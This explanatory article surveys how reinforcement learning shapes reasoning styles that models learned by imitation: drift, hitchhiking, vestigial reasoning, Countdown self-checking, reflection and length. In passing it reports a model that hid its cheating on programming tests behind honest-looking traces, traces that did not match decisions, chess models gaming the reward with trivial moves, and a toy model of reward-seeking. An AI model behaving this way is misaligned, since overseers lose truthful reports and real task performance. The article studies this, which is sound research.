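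Reflection was similarly surprised by the effect of style when it rewrote the reasoning traces in Beam's conversational SFT data to be shorter and less formulaic. The new model scored the same as the old one before RL but improved much faster during it. The reward came from a model that judged the final response, rather than from checkable answers. The result still suggests that the wording of demonstrations can affect later training even when it doesn't change the starting score.

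### Traits that make no difference

R1's use of "I" presumably has no effect on whether an answer is right. On average, outcome reward neither strengthens nor weakens such a neutral trait, but each update uses a small sample, in which chance will usually favor or penalize it. If three of the 16 responses in a group have a neutral trait, and every response has an even chance of being correct, the success rates with and without the trait will typically differ by about 0.3 by chance. That is three times the real advantage of double-checking in the example above. It would take about 90 such groups to distinguish an advantage of 0.1 from chance with reasonable confidence.

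These accidents average out for a trait with a real advantage. A neutral trait has no advantage to push its frequency in a consistent direction, so the frequency wanders, like that of a neutral gene in a small population. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* simulates this with three possible actions, two equally good and one worse. Twenty runs that all started with the two good actions equally likely ended with very different mixtures of them. The spread was wider with small batches and a high learning rate. The same wandering in wording is one possible source of language drift, in which traces move away from ordinary human language.

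Geodesic also found that training systematically favors whichever correct variant is already most common, an effect the simple formula misses. In its model, each action has its own parameter, and training changes that parameter in proportion to the action's probability times its advantage. Suppose 30% of a model's responses are correct and use "Wait", 10% are correct and use "However", and 60% are wrong. The mean reward is 0.4, so both kinds of correct response have an advantage of 0.6. But the product is 0.18 for "Wait" and only 0.06 for "However", because the model samples "Wait" three times as often. The gap between them grows, and "Wait" eventually dominates. Rad and colleagues reach the same result for their model of GRPO, in which training comes to favor one of several equally correct ways of answering, the one that was most probable at the start, until it dominates.

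This result differs from the zero in the simple formula because the two models differ in what a parameter controls. In the simple formula, one parameter controls the trait in both correct and incorrect responses, so the gains and losses cancel. In Geodesic's model, correct responses with "Wait" have their own parameter. A neural network fits neither description exactly, since each parameter affects many responses to different degrees. Geodesic cautions that the details depend on the choice of what each parameter controls, and that toy models don't prove anything about language models. If the effect does carry over, it favours the imitated style, because a model fine-tuned on R1's traces starts RL with that style in most of its responses. Even a useless part of the style would begin as the majority variant.

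### Hitchhiking

GRPO credits whole responses, so a useless phrase in a successful response gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem. Biologists call it hitchhiking when a neutral gene spreads because it sits near a useful one, and the comparison fits here, though not in every case.

Suppose a model writes "Wait" in half of its responses. It carries out a real check 80% of the time after writing the word and 20% of the time otherwise. A check raises the success rate from 50% to 70%. Responses with "Wait" then succeed 66% of the time and the others 54%, so "Wait" gets a push of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.03, even though only the check improves the success rate.

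"Wait" is useful for this model because it makes a check more likely. Removing it would lower accuracy, as happened when Hu and colleagues blocked such words. Outcome reward doesn't favor replacing it with a different cue that works equally well.

On average, outcome reward does not directly favor or discourage a phrase that comes after the useful step. Suppose the model completes a check, settles on its answer and sometimes adds "This confirms the result". That sentence gets a positive advantage in each of the many successful responses that contain it. But the model is equally likely to succeed whether or not it adds the sentence, so responses that omit it at that point get just as much credit, and the effects cancel out over enough samples.

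RL can reinforce a phrase that doesn't affect the reward in two ways. The phrase can appear by chance in the successful responses of a small sample. Or the same parameters can produce both the phrase and the useful behaviour, so that an update that strengthens one strengthens the other. The second route seems likely after SFT, which teaches checks and stock phrases from the same text. If a model has learned to write "in the manner of R1" as a single tendency, RL that rewards R1's checking will also reinforce its "hmm". How tightly a network ties such traits together has to be measured, because it can't be derived from the formula.

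### Vestigial reasoning

Text can also stay in the trace after it stops being useful. Some researchers call this vestigial reasoning, after organs that have lost their function during evolution.

Suppose that early in training, writing out a certain consideration helps the model reach the right answer, so RL makes it more common. The same updates also adjust the computation that produces the answer. After enough training, the model may be able to reach the answer without writing the consideration down. If so, responses with and without it succeed equally often, $a-b$ is zero, and RL leaves the consideration at roughly the frequency it had reached.

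In one test, RL had taught a model to approve or deny loan applications according to a hidden rule about the applicant's nationality. When the experimenters made the trained model answer immediately, without a reasoning trace, most of its decisions stayed the same. The model no longer needed the trace to make those decisions, even though the trace had looked like the basis for them.

The same setting shows how RL can favour reasoning that never helped. If the hidden rule is to approve applicants with a negative net income, a model that discusses income will usually, and sensibly, reject them and lose the reward. Responses that give other reasons do better by comparison, so RL reinforces them, even though those reasons have nothing to do with the rule.

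Vestigial text may be mostly confined to easy tasks, because the network can easily make the loan decision in a single step, while nobody expects a model to solve a hard contest problem that way. Also, if a model gives the same answer without its trace, that doesn't show that it doesn't use the trace when there is one.

Sceptics add that some of the best-known cases come from models tested outside their training conditions, or from RL that wasn't based on outcomes alone. In one experiment, OpenAI penalized a model for writing about cheating on programming tests. The model then wrote long traces that looked like honest attempts, but cheated anyway. The penalty on the content of the traces can explain this behaviour without assuming that it includes traits left over from imitation.

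The objection about length is probably the most important in practice. A reward for correct answers alone doesn't penalize useless text, except when a long response hits a limit before it reaches an answer. Many readers expect a length penalty to remove most of the useless text. Such a penalty makes $a-b$ negative for that text, but the reward then depends on the trace as well as the outcome. The penalty may also encourage the model to fit more reasoning into fewer words, which would make the trace harder to read.

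In distillation, a student copies its teacher's idle steps along with the useful ones, so its traces can contain leftovers from training that the student never went through. The student's own RL then puts no particular pressure on it to drop them.

### Does RL only sharpen what is there?

In this account, RL selects among things the model already does. The strong version of this view, called behaviour sharpening, is that RL creates no new responses and only makes some of those the starting model could already produce more frequent.

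The main evidence comes from pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that RL-trained models outperform their base models with one attempt, but that the base models overtake them as the number of attempts grows. This can happen if RL strengthens an approach that works on some problems but not others. In a hypothetical case, a base model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%. RL strengthens the approach that works on A, raising its success rate to 90%, but B needs a different approach and its rate falls to zero. Average single-attempt accuracy rises from 16% to 45%, but with 256 attempts the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the RL-trained model solves only A.

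*RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by RL, by SFT on reasoning traces, and by SFT followed by RL, at three sizes from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model generated 256 responses to every problem in three sets of contest mathematics, and the researchers grouped responses that shared a lot of text. RL sharply reduced the number of distinct incorrect responses, whether it started from a base model or an SFT model. It also reduced the number of distinct correct responses. SFT increased the number of distinct correct responses without removing the incorrect ones.

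They then split the responses into sentences, grouped the sentences by meaning into 2,000 clusters, and graphed which clusters followed which. In every model, a few clusters came up often and most came up rarely. RL made the drop in frequency from common to rare clusters about 2.5 times steeper, concentrating the reasoning in fewer kinds of step. SFT made the drop about a third as steep, spreading the reasoning over many more kinds of step.

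This is what we would expect from selection, and it suggests that SFT supplies variety and RL reduces it. However, the models came from different teams, which used different data and settings, so the comparison isn't purely between RL and SFT. The measure of distinct responses is also based on shared strings of characters, so it can count two solutions with the same idea and different wording as different. Some of the narrowing may therefore be in surface style. *BODHI* (2026) similarly argues that solutions that differ only in variable names or the order of an addition don't amount to real exploration.

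Narrowing of wording can by itself affect what happens to an imitated style. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory, describes work in which RL acted as an "echo chamber" and settled on a single output format from the pretraining data. This resembles the winner-take-all result in the toy models, though RL can also favor a format because the model reasons better in it.

Liu and colleagues (2025), who developed ProRL, a method of prolonged RL, dispute the strong version of sharpening. According to *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), they hold that RL can expand what a model can solve if it runs for long enough. Matsutani and colleagues note that ProRL started from a model distilled from R1, so imitation had widened the model's range of approaches before RL began.

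The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Rad and colleagues show that RL can't create a response whose starting probability is zero, but a language model gives almost every string of tokens some tiny probability. In practice, a response must be common enough for training to sample it. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so even a large test can't reliably tell a rare ability from an absent one. Long training can also make one rare step common, which makes the next step likely enough to sample.

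Selection can favor different approaches on different problems. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that RL can teach a model to use different strategies from its pretraining on different problems, and that choosing a strategy sometimes contributes more than getting better at it. This means $a-b$ can be positive on one kind of problem and negative on another. A model that can tell the two kinds apart can keep double-checking on long calculations and drop it on easy ones. The average frequency of double-checking across all problems would hide this change.

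### RL's preference for small changes

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld et al., 2025) argues that RL tends to find solutions close to the model it started from. Many policies can solve a new task equally well. SFT pulls a model towards the policy that produced the demonstrations, however far away it is. RL trains on the model's own samples, so it mostly reweights text that was already probable under the model. Matsutani and colleagues cite the paper for the finding that RL preserves more of a model's earlier abilities than SFT does.

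The counting example shows roughly how large the effect is. Of 100 starting responses, 52 were correct, and 12 of those included double-checking. The always-correct policy closest to the starting model keeps those 52 responses in their original proportions, and its KL divergence from the starting model is $\log(1/0.52)$, or about 0.65. The divergence rises to $\log(1/0.12)$, or about 2.1, for a policy that is always correct and always double-checks, and to about 0.9 for one that is always correct and never double-checks. Both of these policies change the model more than the reward requires, so favoring small changes helps preserve a trait that the reward doesn't measure.

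*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* tracks a fixed set of features in a model's internal activity during RL. The changes were small and gradual, which fits Shenfeld and colleagues' argument. But they were concentrated in formatting-related features in the late layers, so a small overall change isn't evidence that the style stayed the same. Adjusting those features directly, without RL, recovered around 80% of the improvement. The paper concludes that RL mainly draws out what the model had already learned.

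### Traits that pay off in many tasks

The formula covers a single question, but developers train on many kinds of task at once. If the same parameters control a trait in all of them, the total push on the trait is roughly the sum of the pushes from each task. Suppose training mixes 100 kinds of task in equal proportions. A general habit that raises success by two percentage points on every task has an average advantage of 0.02. A trick that raises success by 30 points on one kind of task and has no effect on the others averages only 0.003, although in training on that task alone its advantage would be 0.30. More variety in training therefore helps a general habit, such as testing a result in a second way, more than it helps a phrase or shortcut that suits one type of puzzle.

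*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, formalizes this kind of reasoning in a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL, and the researchers tested it on language models in several RL pipelines. They aim to give researchers a common basis for testing arguments about RL that have so far been mostly qualitative.

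An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, shows how a rare trait could come to dominate if training is varied enough. Its example is reward-seeking, in which a language model reasons about what will earn reward and acts on that. Each response either seeks reward or relies on a skill specific to the task. The model gets better at each approach with use, so $a$ and $b$ are no longer fixed, and practice in one environment partly carries over to similar ones. If reward-seeking has an advantage at the start and carries over at least as well as the specific skills do, adding environments makes it more likely to dominate. More variety can offset a lower starting frequency, which weakens the earlier conclusion that a trait at 0.1% has little chance without demonstrations.

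That result depends on strong assumptions, including that getting better at a task in one way doesn't help with the other. One commenter also objected that the theoretical model leaves out how much training each skill takes to learn. If reward-seeking only works by using the specific skill in every environment, a language model might do better to improve that skill and never learn the extra step of seeking reward.

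## Self-checking and backtracking

Much of the evidence on what happens to self-checking during RL comes from the number puzzle Countdown. The player combines a few given numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Checking an attempt takes one line of arithmetic, but finding a solution may take many attempts. A model that notices a failed attempt and starts again should therefore do much better than one that doesn't.

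### Priming for Countdown

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues trained two base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with the same 250 steps of RL on Countdown. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, plus 0.1 for a correct format. Both models started with low accuracy. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate, and it finished at about 60% correct, compared with about 30% for Llama.

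The researchers suspected that Qwen already showed reasoning behaviours that Llama lacked, and they looked for four of them. In the puzzle above, a model that writes "30 + 25 − 3 × 4 = 43, which is too high" is verifying a result. If it then drops that attempt for another, it is backtracking. Working back from the target, using the fact that 8 × 4 is 32, is backward chaining. Setting out to make 8 from the other three numbers first is subgoal setting. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to count each behaviour in the models' responses. Before RL, Qwen showed all four far more often than Llama did, and even the much larger Llama-3.1-70B rarely backtracked.

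Qwen and Llama differ in many other ways, so the counts alone couldn't show that the habits mattered. To test this, Gandhi and colleagues primed the models before RL with solutions to 1,200 puzzles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the solutions, following instructions about which behaviours to use and avoid. One set of solutions used all four behaviours, one used only backtracking, and three paired backtracking with one of the others. Two more sets served as controls, one with empty reasoning traces and one with placeholder tokens filling traces of realistic length.

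After priming with backtracking, Llama improved during RL about as much as Qwen. After priming with either control, Llama reached only 30–35%, roughly the same as without priming, so longer responses alone didn't help. Training on the empty traces harmed Qwen, which then stopped exploring the behaviours.

The researchers also primed Llama with traces that used all four behaviours but ended in wrong answers. After RL, it performed as well as when it had been primed with correct traces. A failed Countdown solution can still contain correct arithmetic, a comparison with the target and a fresh attempt, and RL then favours the responses in which those steps lead to the right answer.

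Because priming on Countdown solutions might teach little beyond Countdown, the researchers also tried midtraining, which is continued pretraining on selected documents before fine-tuning. They trained Llama on mathematical web pages that a model had rewritten as questions, thoughts and answers. With 8.3 million tokens of pages rich in the four behaviours, Llama matched Qwen after RL and kept using the behaviours throughout RL. With the same amount of text from pages that showed little of them, Llama improved only slightly.

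### What RL kept and what it dropped

When Llama had learned all four behaviours, RL made backtracking and verification more common and subgoal setting and backward chaining rarer. But each of the latter two survived RL when the demonstrations had paired it only with backtracking. The puzzle and the reward were the same in each case, so whether either behaviour survived depended on what else the model had learned to do, rather than simply on whether the behaviour is useful for Countdown.

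Gandhi and colleagues say that RL amplifies useful behaviours and suppresses others, but this doesn't explain the difference between the two cases. Perhaps the behaviours can replace one another, so that planning adds little when a model already compares every attempt with the target, but may be necessary when it hasn't learned to verify. Another possibility is that if nearly every response contains subgoals after the paired priming, RL has few responses without them to compare, and the habit stays whether or not it helps. The published experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

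Early in the Qwen run, the model wrote out its judgements, as in "8\*35 is 280 which is too high". Later in training it stopped commenting and simply tried one combination after another until it reached the target. In the puzzle above, such a trace would give three results, 43, 23 and 32, and then the answer. The model must still compare each result with 32, since it stops at the third, but the comparison now happens in the network's internal computation rather than in the text.

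RL could favour this change even though the reward doesn't depend on wording. Responses in this experiment were limited to 1,024 tokens, so a model that leaves out the comments can fit in more attempts. If the comparison works equally well without words, the comments only reduce the chance of finding a solution within the limit. This explanation is a guess, and Gandhi and colleagues give only one example of the change.

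Models can still reject failed attempts in writing after RL. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) prints a Countdown trace from a Qwen model after RL, in which the target is 194 and the model writes "Still not 194" after repeated failures. The model also tries the same sequence of sums twice, so the written check tested each result but didn't stop the model from repeating an attempt it had already ruled out.

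Counting written checks doesn't show whether a model has stopped checking or now checks silently. The instructions for GPT-4o-mini gave "This sequence results in 1, which is not equal to 22" as an example of verification, and a bare list of attempts contains no such sentence. A falling count in a successful model is therefore weak evidence that it has stopped checking.

### How much backtracking to demonstrate

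Gandhi and colleagues varied which behaviours the demonstrations contained, while Cai and colleagues varied the amount of a single behaviour. Cai's group worked mainly with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and eight kinds of puzzle: Countdown, Sudoku, geometry, logic puzzles about neighbours, statements about one another's truth, the colours of a rotated cube, rules for transforming lists, and Arc 1D, in which the model infers a rule that changes a row of cells.

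For Countdown, Sudoku and Arc 1D, a program generated the demonstrations, so the researchers could set the number of backtracks. In Countdown and Sudoku, the program built a tree of possible moves, traced the path to the solution, and added wrong branches followed by a return. In Arc 1D, it applied a wrong transformation and then tried again. The accuracies below are percentages for the same model trained in different ways.

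| Puzzle | No training | RL alone | No backtracks shown, then RL | Best number of backtracks | Best number shown, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc 1D | 1.8 | 23.4 | 90.8 | 0 | 90.8 |
| Countdown | 0.4 | 47.9 | 38.9 | 1 | 69.7 |
| Sudoku | 0.0 | 0.0 | 14.4 | 5 | 28.9 |

In Countdown, demonstrations that went straight to the solution left the model worse off than no demonstrations, plausibly because they taught it to commit to its first idea, which made retries too rare for RL to reinforce. One backtrack per demonstration was enough to reverse the effect. In Sudoku, training broke down with either one backtrack or ten, and in Arc 1D every added backtrack lowered accuracy.

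Cai and colleagues conclude that harder problems need more backtracks in the demonstrations. Their results fit this, but they tested only three puzzles, which differ in more than difficulty. The Arc 1D demonstrations also came from hand-written transformation rules, which may have given the model most of what it needed to know. It's safer to conclude that the best number of backtracks depends on the puzzle and that adding more can make results worse.

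Whether the imitated traces ended in correct answers mattered little here too. The researchers fine-tuned three versions of the model on Countdown traces from QwQ-32B, a stronger reasoning model. One version learned from traces with correct answers, one from traces with wrong answers, and one from traces with no readable answer. All three reached similar rewards after RL, and even the version trained on wrong answers finished slightly ahead of a model trained by RL alone.

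However, models primed on questions that were each paired with the trace for a different question scored 0% on all three puzzles after RL. One of them wrote a Countdown trace that imitated the language of backtracking, with a "Wait", a return to an earlier step and a statement that the new result matched the problem. But one of its subtractions was wrong, and the expression it submitted had little to do with its steps.

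The wrong-answer traces work with the numbers in the question, so a model trained on them learns to attempt the problem, while a model trained on the mismatched traces learns to ignore it. RL could do little to correct this, because almost no response earned the reward for a correct answer. Cai and colleagues suggest that the model had learned the false pairing too strongly to unlearn it. Models that had seen fewer than about 5,000 mismatched pairs did pick up a faint signal after 60 to 80 steps.

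For each of the eight puzzles, the researchers also trained a model by RL alone, had it write short solutions, fine-tuned the original model on those, and ran RL again. With correct solutions, this beat RL alone on every puzzle except Countdown and Sudoku, the two that depend most on search. Short traces without backtracking can therefore be useful priming, which qualifies the results from Countdown. During RL, responses grew longer in models that had imitated spoken search, as in Countdown, and shorter in models that had imitated a direct answer, as in the list puzzles. RL seems to have strengthened whichever pattern the model started with, but the two patterns were used on different puzzles, so the puzzles could account for the difference.

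### Learning to retry from one's own attempts

The demonstrations described so far came from a stronger model or a search program. *SkillFactory* (Sprague, Lu and colleagues, 2025) made its demonstrations from the student's own work. The student wrote 64 attempts at each question and then judged them. A program kept only the correct judgements of whether an attempt had succeeded. It then combined attempts and judgements into traces in a mixed order, linked them with phrases such as "Let me reconsider", and ended each trace with a correct attempt. Tags marked every attempt and every judgement.

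The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on puzzles with three numbers and tested it on puzzles with four to six. They compared several kinds of demonstration, each followed by the same GRPO training.

| Demonstrations | Accuracy before RL (%) | Accuracy after RL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 | 15.8 |
| The model's own correct solutions | 2.6 | 9.7 |
| Traces from DeepSeek-R1 | 11.7 | 21.2 |
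| The model's own attempts, rearranged | 2.8 | 25.1 |

Before RL, the model that had imitated R1 solved far more puzzles than the model trained on rearranged traces, but it was behind afterwards. The rearranged traces were evidently a better starting point for RL. As in the experiment by Cai and colleagues, imitating only successful solutions was worse than not imitating at all.

After RL, the model still checked itself openly, inside the tags. On four-number puzzles it averaged 2.3 attempts and 7.1 reflections per response. Sprague and colleagues found both tagged and untagged checks in its Countdown traces, and the tagged ones also appeared on tasks it wasn't trained on, such as multiplication. This differs from Qwen's silent checking. The tags may have helped, since the model learned reflection as a separate, labelled step, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to tell.

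The quality of the model's checks varied. The researchers scored its judgements with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a check misses cases or raises false alarms.

| Task | F1 for recognizing correct answers | F1 for recognizing wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown, three numbers | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Countdown, four numbers | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Making a four-letter word from given letters | 0.34 | 0.82 |
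| Three-digit multiplication | 0.35 | 0.81 |

The last two scores for wrong answers are less impressive than they look, because a checker that rejected everything would score 0.82 if 70% of the answers were wrong. On these tasks, the habit of checking had transferred better than the ability to check accurately. When the researchers forced the model to try again, its accuracy rose from 17.5% to 22.8% on Countdown but fell from 14.6% to 12.1% on the word puzzles. This is consistent with retries helping only when the model can tell a good answer from a bad one.

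The order of the demonstrations also affected the result. Without that order, the model made 10.7 attempts per response on four-number puzzles instead of 2.3, and RL did not remove the extra attempts. Its judgements on the word puzzles and multiplication were also less reliable.

The advantage over a teacher's traces was smaller on harder material. With 1,000 demonstrations of contest mathematics and science, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 42.1% after RL when the demonstrations were its own rearranged attempts and 33.5% when they were traces from QwQ. With 10,000 demonstrations, it averaged 40.6% with its own attempts and 42.5% with QwQ's traces. Sprague and colleagues think a model learns to retry from a few examples and gains little from more, but keeps learning new strategies and knowledge from additional teacher traces.

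### Chess and chemistry

The models trained with RL in these Countdown experiments have at most 7 billion parameters, and few tasks are as easy to check as a sum. Chess is a tougher test. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on several kinds of chess data and then applied RL, with a chess engine scoring the answers. Another model labelled each trace for the four behaviours from Countdown, as well as for explicit self-correction and tree search.

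RL had no consistent effect on these behaviours. In the stronger models, some became more common and others less common. The weaker models used nearly all of them less. The weaker models were also the most prone to gaming the reward with trivial moves, such as pushing an edge pawn. In one of them, the share of such moves rose from 4% before RL to 55% afterwards. A safe pawn move needs no analysis, so a model that plays one does not need to backtrack.

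In one data set, a program turned a chess engine's search into sentences, including branches, replies and rejected lines ("No, I don't like this direction"). After RL, the model trained on this data chose worse moves than one trained on ordinary traces from another language model. Its legal moves ranked on average at 0.53 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), compared with 0.60 for the other model, though it did as well or better on three other chess tasks. Dionisopoulos and colleagues suspect that the program's stock phrases caused the worse move choices. In a separate test, a small model fine-tuned on this data could predict 71% of the data's tokens almost with certainty, so much of the training went into memorizing wording instead of learning chess.

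In all twelve training runs, RL increased the share of moves mentioned in the traces that were legal, although the reward didn't measure this. The share was between 33% and 53% before RL and between 45% and 90% afterwards. A trace about the real position is presumably more likely to end in a good move. But the share can also rise because a model mentions simpler moves. In the run where trivial moves reached 55%, the legal share rose from 33% to 76%.

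Even when the facts in a trace became more accurate, the trace did not always lead to the move the model played. Two of the larger runs began with SFT mostly on bare answers. One model learned to name the best move immediately, and the other learned to give the next four to six moves and an evaluation. Both played well after RL, but the first model's reasoning no longer matched its moves. In one example, it wrote about moving its king and activating its rooks, then pushed a pawn it had not mentioned. Its average reasoning-quality score from a judge model fell from 5.0 to 2.2 out of 10, while the other model's went from 4.9 to 5.1. The judge agreed only moderately with two human experts, but its errors probably don't explain a difference that large. When a model can already choose a move without reasoning, a check in its trace may not affect the move it plays.

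Results from a larger model are also mixed. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (Narayanan, Bou and colleagues, 2025) describes ether0, a 24-billion-parameter model that answers questions about molecules. It first learned to imitate shortened versions of R1's traces. Many of these had wrong answers, because R1 solved fewer than 1% of the problems in some categories. Training continued with RL on separate groups of tasks, then distillation, then RL on all the tasks together.

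Narayanan and colleagues counted the four behaviours during training and found that they became more common in tasks such as proposing a molecule with a given formula. The counts hardly changed in predicting reactions or working out a molecule's structure from its chemical name, though responses grew longer. Neither the counts nor response length changed much in completing a partial molecule or changing its solubility. When the researchers compared the model with a version trained without reasoning traces, they found that reasoning helped most on the tasks where the behaviours had spread. This fits the account in which RL spreads a habit only where responses with it succeed more often. But the intermediate distillation filtered traces for quality, so RL wasn't the only influence on the counts.

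### Does reflection change the answer?

A model can keep the habit of checking its answers without ever correcting them. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how often this happens in contest mathematics. They collected 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, and used another model to mark every point where a response reached a possible final answer. They called everything between one such answer and the next a reflection. Human reviewers agreed with 94% of the marks they checked.

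More than 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually less than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the tokens, depending on the model, but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. GRPO provides no training signal on problems that a model always solves, which may be why unnecessary checks persist on easy problems.

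Kang and colleagues also compared each of two models before and after RL. Both had first learned from long reasoning traces, so the comparison directly tests what RL does to an imitated habit.

| Model size | Gain in accuracy of the first answer (points) | Gain from later reflection (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | +7.7 | +0.1 |
| 32 billion parameters | +4.6 | +0.3 |

RL made the models better at reaching the right answer but hardly any better at fixing a wrong one. Imitation had much the same effect. The researchers cut traces off after each of the first six answers and fine-tuned two models on each version, keeping the total number of tokens equal. Training on the longest version raised accuracy by about 4 points over the shortest, and all but 0.3 points of that gain came from better first answers. They attribute the gain to repeated solutions in the training data, which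 show a student model several ways to solve the same problem.

Demonstrations of successful correction didn't teach correction either. The researchers varied the share of traces in which the teacher fixed a mistake from none to all, but the student's chance of following a wrong answer with a right one stayed between about 4% and 6%. Students therefore seldom corrected a mistake at the next attempt even when there was one to correct. The 2% alone couldn't show this, because it could have been low simply because most first answers were already right.

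*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that the checks DeepSeek-R1 made after giving an answer fixed only five failed answers, all by correcting the format. In many failed traces, the model started over without identifying what had gone wrong.

Counting reflective phrases is a poor way to measure self-checking. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) searched R1's outputs for 17 such expressions, including "recheck" and "think again", but "wait" made up about 97.2% of the matches, so the count was in effect a count of one word. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!* (2025) notes that these words often mark a change of approach but can also start loops of needless validation, and it proposes removing them to save tokens. But Hu and colleagues found that accuracy dropped when they blocked a similar list. Whether such a word is useful or wasteful can depend on where it appears in the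 trace.

*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* measures how much individual reasoning steps affect a model's confidence in its original answer. The researchers slightly change the numbers in a step, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those changed too, and average the two effects. On a set of mathematics problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B moved its confidence by no more than half a percentage point, compared with about 35% for the much larger Kimi-K2.6. Most of these low-effect steps were intermediate calculations, but some were checks. In one case, the researchers corrupted the earlier steps but left a correct check in place, and the model ignored the check and gave a wrong answer.

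The same paper shows that an ignored check can still be useful. By adding a particular pattern to the model's internal activity, the researchers could make it attend to the check and correct its error. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) also found that a 4-billion-parameter model could often point to the earliest mistake in a short calculation when asked to look for one. Small models therefore have some ability to find errors, even if they rarely use it after settling on an answer.

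There is also some evidence that late reflection matters more than its share of the corrections suggests. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first answer, its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, a quarter more errors. On the 2025 AIME, accuracy fell by 5.8 points. Part of the loss may have come from the program that detected answers, which could stop the model too early.

The larger difficulty is that Kang and colleagues count a reflection only after the model has produced a possible final answer. If the model corrects a mistake or abandons a false start before then, any benefit counts towards the accuracy of its first answer. Better checking along the way could therefore account for a good deal of the 7.7 points that the smaller model gained on first answers.

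This partly reconciles the contest results with Countdown. In Countdown, the model searches mostly by trying combinations and comparing each result with a known target, so RL should strengthen checking. Contest mathematics provides no such target. The model can sometimes substitute a solution back into an equation, but often it can only repeat the derivation, and it is then likely to repeat the mistake. A check that comes after the answer also rarely affects the reward, so RL puts little pressure on the model to improve such checks, or to remove them unless they use up the space for the answer.

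## Length and verbosity

Distilled models begin RL with long traces. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 averaged about 12,500 tokens per response on problems from the 2024 AIME. After a first stage of RL, with a reward that depended only on whether the answer was correct, the model averaged about 5,400 tokens with about the same accuracy.

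People use "verbosity" for three different things. A model counting the primes below 50 might try a second method, such as crossing out the multiples of 2, 3, 5 and 7 (more search), go through its finished list three more times (repeated checking), or use thirty words to introduce its test of 49 (wordy phrasing). A token count combines all three, but they affect success differently. More search can find an answer that the model would otherwise miss. Repeated checking seldom changes the answer, as Kang and colleagues found, and wordy phrasing presumably has no effect unless it leads to a useful step.

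### When more search pays

If long responses succeed more often than short ones, RL makes them more common. Suppose each attempt at a Countdown puzzle has a 10% chance of working and the model recognizes a solution when it finds one. The model then succeeds 65% of the time with ten attempts and 88% with twenty. If it can't recognize a solution, it has to pick an attempt blindly, and its chance of success stays at 10% however many attempts it makes.

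Length and accuracy often rise together, but longer responses don't guarantee better reasoning. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model, describes a run in which responses to contest problems grew to more than 20,000 tokens on average while accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 68% to 80%. *Logic-RL* (2025) compares two runs on logic puzzles. One model became much more accurate while its responses became slightly shorter, and the other wrote more and more without improving. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) tested encouraging length directly. Responses grew, and more of them were cut off before finishing. Accuracy suffered in every variant except one that rewarded reasoning actions instead of length.

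Outcome reward can also remove the reasoning trace. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports that in an experiment on audio questions, ordinary GRPO shortened responses almost to nothing, as the model learned to answer without reasoning first.

### Easy problems get longer too

A model that learns to search longer on hard problems may also write more on problems it could already solve. Wan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation*, measured this in Qwen3-4B-Base, which had not imitated long traces before RL. At several points in training, they selected the test questions that the model answered correctly at least 87.5% of the time, then tracked the length of its responses to those questions. Accuracy stayed roughly level while the responses kept getting longer. By step 400, the responses were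 40–45% longer than the shortest average length the model had reached while still answering the questions reliably.

On these easy questions, reflection words and repeated word pairs both became much more common, so at least part of the added length was repeated checking or wordy phrasing. Training only on hard problems raised the excess length to 50–58% and improved overall accuracy by 11.8 points, the same gain as with the full mixture.

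Wan and colleagues argue that, under GRPO, a model learns nothing from questions it always gets right, but training on hard questions still changes the parameters it uses for easy ones. Its solutions to easy questions can then grow longer, and the reward doesn't restore the short ones because the longer ones are also correct. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) likewise finds that responses to problems a model already solves tend to get longer as training goes on.

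### The limit on response length

RL software stops each response at a maximum number of tokens, such as 8K (about 8,000). A response that reaches the limit usually has no final answer, so it earns nothing even if the model was close to the right one. He, Liu and colleagues show that the expected reward on a question is the product of two factors:

$$J = p_{\text{fin}} \times a_{\text{fin}}$$

Here $p_{\text{fin}}$ is the share of responses that finish within the limit, and $a_{\text{fin}}$ is the accuracy of those responses. If 60% finish and half of those are correct, the reward averages 0.30. If the model writes less, so that 95% finish but only 45% of those are correct, the average rises to about 0.43. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) accordingly counts truncation as a length penalty on correct responses that exceed the limit.

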